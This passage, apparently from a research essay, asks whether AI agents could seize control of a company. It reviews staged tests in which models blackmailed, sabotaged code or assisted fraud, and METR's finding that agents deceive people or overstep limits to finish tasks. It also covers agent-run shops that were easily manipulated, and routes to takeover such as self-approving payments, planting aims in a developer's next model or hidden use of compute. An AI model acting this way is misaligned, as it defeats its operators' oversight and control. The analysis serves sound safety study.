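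*Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on prompting models to reason through ethical questions, repeats the blackmail scenario and another in which the model could leak confidential files to a competitor. Models from several developers clearly refused to leak the files. In the blackmail scenario they mostly refused or hedged, and some ran out of space while apparently still working toward a refusal. This left the prompting method almost nothing to improve. The paper concludes that a real test will need harder and less public scenarios, which seems right, since developers have had a year to train their models on stories like the blackmail one.

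*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), by the original researchers, uses new scenarios to describe four more failures in frontier models acting as autonomous agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabeling, and coaching whistleblowers. These are case studies, so they show that such behaviour occurs but are a poor guide to how common it is.

These failures would have different consequences at Larkfield. An agent that sabotages code works against the company. An agent that assists a fraud may have no hostile aim, but it lets someone who does use its access. A dishonest clerk who persuaded Larkfield's agent to help would in effect hold all five grants, and would add the planning ability that agents often lack. Many people would approve of whistleblowing in some cases, but an agent's operators could still reject it.

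### How far staged tests predict conduct

Anthropic warned from the start against reading the 2025 rates as forecasts. Fortune (2025) reports that the company deliberately limited the models' choices to force them to act in certain ways, and the researchers said that leading models would normally refuse harmful requests. Real offices offer more options, so an agent facing replacement at Larkfield could object openly, ask a director to reconsider or keep sorting the mail. Few offices leave the two crucial facts, the planned replacement and the executive's secret, in the same mailbox.

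In judging whether agents might attempt harm, METR relied mainly on incidents in real use, cheating during its own evaluations, and the incentives that training creates. It put little weight on staged demonstrations of misalignment or on tests designed to measure how often a model misbehaves. METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it, sometimes egregiously. But outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

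Defenders of staged tests can reply that a company shouldn't have to wait for a real attempt. A contrived scenario can show that a behaviour is possible, much as a crash test shows how a car fails in a collision its driver may never have. The researchers also found similar behaviour in models from different developers, so a quirk of one company's training is an unlikely explanation. The 2025 result is therefore worth taking seriously as a warning, but the 96% figure isn't an estimate of how often the behaviour would occur in an ordinary office.

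The same caution applies to good results. If an agent misbehaves with probability *p* each time it faces a certain dilemma, it passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so even 1,000 clean runs can't rule out a rate as high as 0.3%. If 10,000 companies each put an agent in the same dilemma once a year, that rate would produce about 30 cases of misbehavior a year. This estimate applies only if the real dilemma resembles the test. If the agent behaves well only because it recognizes the story, a company learns very little from more clean runs.

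The evidence therefore supports the fifth premise better if it means that agents will exceed their limits to finish a task than if it means that they will seek control. Agents do sometimes exceed their limits to get a job done, and this alone could lead them to combine permissions in ways nobody approved. Suppose Larkfield's agent has to pay an urgent invoice and the supplier's new bank details are waiting for approval. The agent can approve the change itself, and an agent trying mainly to finish the task may well do so. The company would have failed to control its agent, but the agent wouldn't have been seeking control of the company. The evidence that agents would seek control consists of staged scenarios and arguments about what training might produce.

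### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests whether an agent could use five grants of access to gain control of an organization. The office benchmarks have realistic systems, but nobody in them opposes the agent. METR asked whether agents could run without permission inside an AI developer, not whether they could direct the developer's business. *Agentic Misalignment* gave its models a motive, but they could act on it only through email and in a single confrontation.

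An experiment could start from the simulated company that Yu and colleagues built, since its code and data are public and it already has separate departments and approvers. Researchers would need to add payments, servers and backups, and stop resetting the databases between tasks so that changes accumulate over several simulated weeks. People would have to play at least the directors, the payments clerk and the approvers. These players should be able to speak by phone without the agent listening, and their pay should depend on how well the company does. Some groups should have a harmless agent, so that players don't assume theirs is hostile.

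Three comparisons would cover most of what remains uncertain:

| What varies | Versions | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Read-only; Larkfield's present grants; the same grants with approvals by other people | Whether the computed closure predicts what an agent actually achieves |
| Number of agents | One with every grant; five on one model; five on different models | How much separate agents protect a company |
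| Instructions | Gain as much control as possible; ordinary work that conflicts with the agent's goal; ordinary work without a conflict | Ability in the first version, and disposition in the other two |

The researchers would compute the closure before each run and compare it afterwards with what the agent did. The rules would be incomplete if the agent found a power missing from the closure, and the closure would overstate the danger if the agent never used most of its powers.

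At a fixed point in the run, the researchers would then need to tell the directors what the agent had been doing and have them try to stop it. The directors could withdraw its permissions, call the bank, restore the backups and give staff new instructions. The agent would have organization-wide control only if the directors tried all this and failed, and the staff went on doing what the agent wanted. Merely keeping the servers from working would count as disruption. The researchers should fix these definitions in advance, because afterwards they might be tempted to call any dramatic result a takeover.

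Researchers need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 5% of runs, and 299 for one that occurs in 1%. The table has 27 combinations, so even 59 runs of each comes to 1,593 simulated companies, and paying people to staff them all would be very expensive. Researchers could use language models as the employees in most runs and people in the rest. They would need to check that models and people respond to the agent in roughly the same way, because models might be much too obedient.

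The money, credentials and network would all have to be fake and isolated, because the test is partly meant to show what a determined agent can reach. A few weeks of simulation still can't reproduce nine months of earned trust, a court case or a worker's fear of losing a real job. An agent might also behave well because it recognizes the test, which would weaken a reassuring result about what it chooses to do more than one about what it is able to do. If researchers told a capable agent to take over Larkfield, and it tried hard and failed every time, they would learn something useful about the company regardless of what the agent might choose to do on its own.

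## Agent-run firms, AI developers and the value of controlling one organization

Nobody has run that experiment, but Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems, have put agents in charge of several small businesses. These businesses show what happens when an agent handles nearly every function in a firm, including some that Larkfield withholds from its own agent. They are weak evidence of what a hostile agent would do, because these agents weren't designed to be hostile.

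### Project Vend

In 2025 Anthropic set up a small shop in its San Francisco office, consisting of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. An agent nicknamed Claudius, running on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office chat system. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes the agent's instructions, which described it as the owner, although it owned nothing, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs restocked the fridge and acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

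The shop lost money, largely because customers could talk Claudius out of its own rules. Anthropic reports that employees persuaded it to hand out discount codes and give away goods, including a tungsten cube. When one of them questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

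Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and a new rule that Claudius had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Claudius still needed a person to pay suppliers. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to the procedures.

Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to supervise Claudius. Cash refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, which Anthropic thinks explains why they shared many blind spots. Some of the requests were probably reasonable, so these counts don't measure how often Cash approved a bad one. Still, this is a rare real example of one agent checking another that runs on the same model, and the result isn't encouraging for a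 company that plans to rely on such checks.

Neither agent objected when an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. An employee had to tell them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Another employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Claudius then announced that a staff member named Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the people running the project had to give the job back to Cash.

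Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* later manipulated the vending agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Anyone who can message a gullible agent is therefore a potential risk to the company using it. The same gullibility makes the agent unlikely to keep control of an organization when people object. Anthropic suspects that much of this gullibility comes from training models to be helpful, and a developer could train a more stubborn model.

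### Andon Labs' shop and café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, then gave Luna a debit card and $100,000 and told it to make a profit, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna runs the shop's banking, email, bookkeeping, security cameras, purchasing, pricing and staff rotas (etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026)). Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that it also hires staff and deals with suppliers. Luna can spend money and dismiss staff, neither of which Larkfield's agent can do.

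After five months, just over $60,000 of the money was left, etailment reports. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and the AI model had cost Andon Labs about the same amount. Entrepreneur reports a $62,000 loss after four months, which would roughly agree with etailment's figures if it includes the cost of the model.

Luna's three employees easily got what they wanted. It approved every request for time off, including some that forced the shop to close because it had no staff, and it gave no warning for 27 late arrivals. One employee told the *New York Times* that she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things. Luna eventually dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after a reminder of the lateness policy it had written and forgotten (Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

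The dismissal shows that an agent can exercise power over people when its owner lets it. But Andon Labs is the staff's legal employer, according to Fortune (2026), and its researchers review Luna's messages to them. etailment reports that Andon Labs has stepped in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law.

Andon Labs also owns a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona hires staff, sets prices and pays suppliers. The Israeli news site ynet reports that Mona spent about $38,000 in the first months while the café took in $9,000, and that it ordered 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them. Mona then ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Andon Labs switched it to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which cut back the orders. Business was still poor in November, when *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on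 most days. On many days the model cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

With that switch, Andon Labs overruled Mona in a way that no owner could overrule a human manager. It replaced the model behind every decision Mona made, and the café stayed open under the same name with the same staff. Swedish law and custom also limit the agent. Almost any contract or official filing in Sweden requires BankID, an electronic identity that belongs to a person, and Mona can't get one. ynet reports that Mona found ways around this, but they don't make the authorities recognize it as a person.

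These agents had operational control of their businesses, since they decided day to day what to buy, what to charge and who worked when. They didn't have organization-wide control, because Andon Labs could overrule them whenever it chose. Their poor results are weaker evidence that they lacked it, because an agent that runs a business badly can still be hard to remove. Andon Labs' founder has also pointed to tests in which more ruthless models made more money, and a model like that might be less willing to be overruled.

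### Four organizations compared

Judging by the shops, the number of functions an agent holds is a poor guide to how secure its control would be. The table compares four organizations by who else must approve an important action, how much of the work agents do, and who could take back control. The bank is a typical example, not a real one, and Larkfield is invented.

| Organization | Who must approve a large payment or change | Work done by agents | Who could take control back |
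|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated bank | At least two people in separate departments, with auditors checking that they are separate | A small share, mostly routine | The board, shareholders, courts and a supervisor with power to intervene |
| Larkfield | A clerk, who doesn't check account numbers | Routine tasks in five departments | Any of four pairs, such as the board and its bank |
| Andon Market | Nobody, for ordinary purchases | Nearly all the management and none of the physical work | Andon Labs |
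| Anthropic | Automated monitors check every agent action; people decide on products, large contracts and major training runs | Over a quarter of AI research and development led by agents, and most of the rest shared | The board, founders, staff, cloud providers and governments |

The agent at Andon Market holds the most functions, but it would be the easiest to remove. Andon Labs holds the lease, employs the staff and pays for the model, so it could act without asking anyone. Removal depends on Andon Labs paying attention, though, because every recovery route runs through it. In the terms used for Larkfield, the shop's resilience is therefore zero. If the owner of such a firm died or stopped reading the messages, the bank might keep honouring the debit card until the money ran out. Many small firms have a single owner, and an agent seems more likely to stay in charge through this kind of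 neglect than through a fight.

A bank is harder to take over quietly, and control of it is harder to keep. But regulation didn't stop Nick Leeson from running both trading and settlement at Barings. It mainly ensured that someone with legal power took charge once the losses came out. Larkfield is in some ways in a worse position than either the bank or the shop, because it relies heavily on its agent and has nobody watching it.

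### How much of the work agents lead at Anthropic

AI developers have many human approvers, and agents do an unusually large share of the work. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that it is handing a growing share of AI development to AI. In September 2026 it published an index of that share, using a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to AI working without a person. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, and that it either leads or collaborates on more than 90%.

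At the level called "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a short instruction while a person supervises. Someone else has already decided that the task is worth doing. At the top level, the AI would also identify the problem, work out a solution and put it into use. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic found no work at that level in any area it measured.

Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September. Writing most of a company's code gives an agent no more say over which products the company sells. The figure also comes from Anthropic itself, which published it while trying to sell shares.

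As a partial check, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was developing AI 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 and that the use of AI explained about 80% of the increase. It also found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants (Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*). According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), one of Anthropic's founders said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers can't check much of this themselves.

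People still hold the formal power at Anthropic. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that an independent body elects a majority of the board, while the seven founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the votes on key matters, and four of them can decide how to cast those votes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the independent body. Claude could lead all of the research without gaining a vote. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that, according to the filing, Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, so people there can still stop work that the company has commercial reasons to continue.

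But because power is concentrated in four founders, an agent trying to influence the company would have fewer people to mislead, though the founders would probably be suspicious. Agents could also gain real authority without changing any votes. For example, an agent that runs an experiment and writes up the result can affect which project its supervisors fund next.

Anthropic can't have people check everything its agents do. About 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any time in August, and the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. If a person spent one minute on each, that would take over 100,000 full-time reviewers. Instead, software checks every action before it takes effect, and it blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in August. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people see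 about 50 of those. Oversight therefore depends on whether the automated monitors notice what a person would. If a monitor shared the agents' weaknesses, as Seymour Cash shared Claudius's, a low rate of blocked actions would be much less reassuring.

### When fewer people can refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a leader trying to seize a country would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and many others if he could replace them with AI systems loyal only to him. Without such replacements, the attempt can fail if enough of these people refuse to cooperate. Davidson et al. also warn that whoever builds an AI system could give it a secret loyalty, and that a small group might keep the most powerful systems to itself.

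The same reasoning applies to a company. OpenAI's board gave way in 2023 because the company was worth little without its staff. If agents had been doing nine tenths of the work, the board could have lost every employee and kept most of the company's output. The employees' threat to leave helped the chief executive against the directors, so this safeguard doesn't always favour the people with the formal right to decide, but it does make control harder for anyone the staff reject.

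Anthropic has described a future in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, with people still deciding the direction. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers itself on this path and that human review of code has already become the bottleneck there. Such a company would have far fewer people who could refuse an order or notice that something was wrong than a conventional company doing the same work.

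Part of this also applies to an agent acting for itself. Employees who would refuse to help a dishonest chief executive would also refuse to help an agent, so either could act more easily without them. Fewer people would also be able to run the business without the agent, so the directors might hesitate to switch it off even after discovering what it was doing.

However, Davidson and colleagues focus mainly on people who already hold high positions. A president or chief executive starts with the right to give orders, so AI systems built to follow legitimate instructions might obey them without any fault in the systems' design. A misaligned agent has no such right, so to use the other agents it would have to deceive them, pose as someone they obey, or find that they shared its aims. Project Vend suggests that agents can be easy to deceive, and deception might be unnecessary if the other agents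 were copies of the same misaligned model.

Even a company without staff has owners, customers, suppliers and a state above it. The owners can close the bank account or change the model, as Andon Labs did with Mona. Customers can go elsewhere, and an agent with complete control of the Stockholm café would still make fewer than ten sales on most days. Suppliers can stop delivering. A court can decide who runs the company and order the others to comply. Davidson and colleagues' worst cases involve the capture of the state itself, which leaves nobody able to do this. An agent that captured a pump maker would still have to deal with everyone outside the company.

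For an ordinary company, this reply seems right. It is weaker where the outsiders have also handed their decisions to agents. If Larkfield's bank, main supplier and cloud provider all relied on the same model, they might not count as three independent parties. The outsiders also need to know that something is wrong. If a company has no employees, its owner might learn about the business only from the agent that runs it, and the accounts could look normal for a long time.

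### What one organization would be worth

Even complete control of one company would fall far short of lasting power over human institutions in general. How much it would contribute to a takeover depends mostly on the company's compute (the computing power for training and running AI), money, and reach into other organizations. The table uses Marks and Spencer as the retailer and Anthropic as the developer.

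| | Retailer | Cloud provider | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Enough for shops, warehouses and a website | Data centres that other companies rent, AI developers among them | $8.95 billion spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 |
| Money | £671 million in adjusted annual profit | Very large long-term contracts, including at least $110 billion from Anthropic to Amazon | About $131 billion on hand |
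| Reach | Its customers and suppliers | Every organization that runs its systems there | Every organization that uses its models |

An agent would gain the least from controlling the retailer. The company's annual profit is roughly $900 million, which would pay for under three weeks of Anthropic's computing at the rate of early 2026, and shareholders wouldn't expect the company to spend its profit that way. Disrupting the company would give an agent little leverage over anyone else, since its customers can buy clothes elsewhere. An agent that controlled the retailer would have more money and better information than before, but little it could use against a government.

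A cloud provider offers a usurper much more, because other companies' work depends on its machines. Disruption there could stop thousands of organizations at once. Whoever controlled the records of which machines were busy could also run hidden AI systems more easily. But the provider's largest customers watch their own systems closely and can complain, and engineers can disconnect equipment by hand. Because the provider is so large, many powerful people would also want it back.

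An AI developer may be the most valuable organization to control because it can change the models that other organizations use. The Indian Express reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. If an agent at a developer could give the next model its own aims without anyone noticing, customers would install that model themselves and grant it access to their email, accounts and servers. The model would then hold thousands of positions like that of Larkfield's agent without having to break into any customer's systems. Davidson and colleagues describe the same route for a human insider in their warning about secret loyalties.

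The developer's dependence on others limits this. Anthropic rents much of its computing power, and Daily Sabah puts its commitments at about $114.5 billion with Google and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, in addition to those with Amazon. A usurper would need these companies to keep supplying it, and each could cut off the machines it provides. This is a weaker way to recover control when there are several suppliers, because the usurper could carry on with the others if one acted alone. A complete shutdown would require all of them to act. Anthropic presumably spreads its contracts to avoid depending on one company, and whoever took it over would have the same protection.

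An agent might get most of these benefits without controlling the whole organization. Copying a developer's model would count as theft, not control of the organization, but it could be more useful in a takeover than running a retailer. If a hidden group of agents had used 1% of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026, it would have had about $90 million worth, while the directors still made every decision. A developer that guarded only against losing control of the company could therefore miss the losses that matter most to people outside it.
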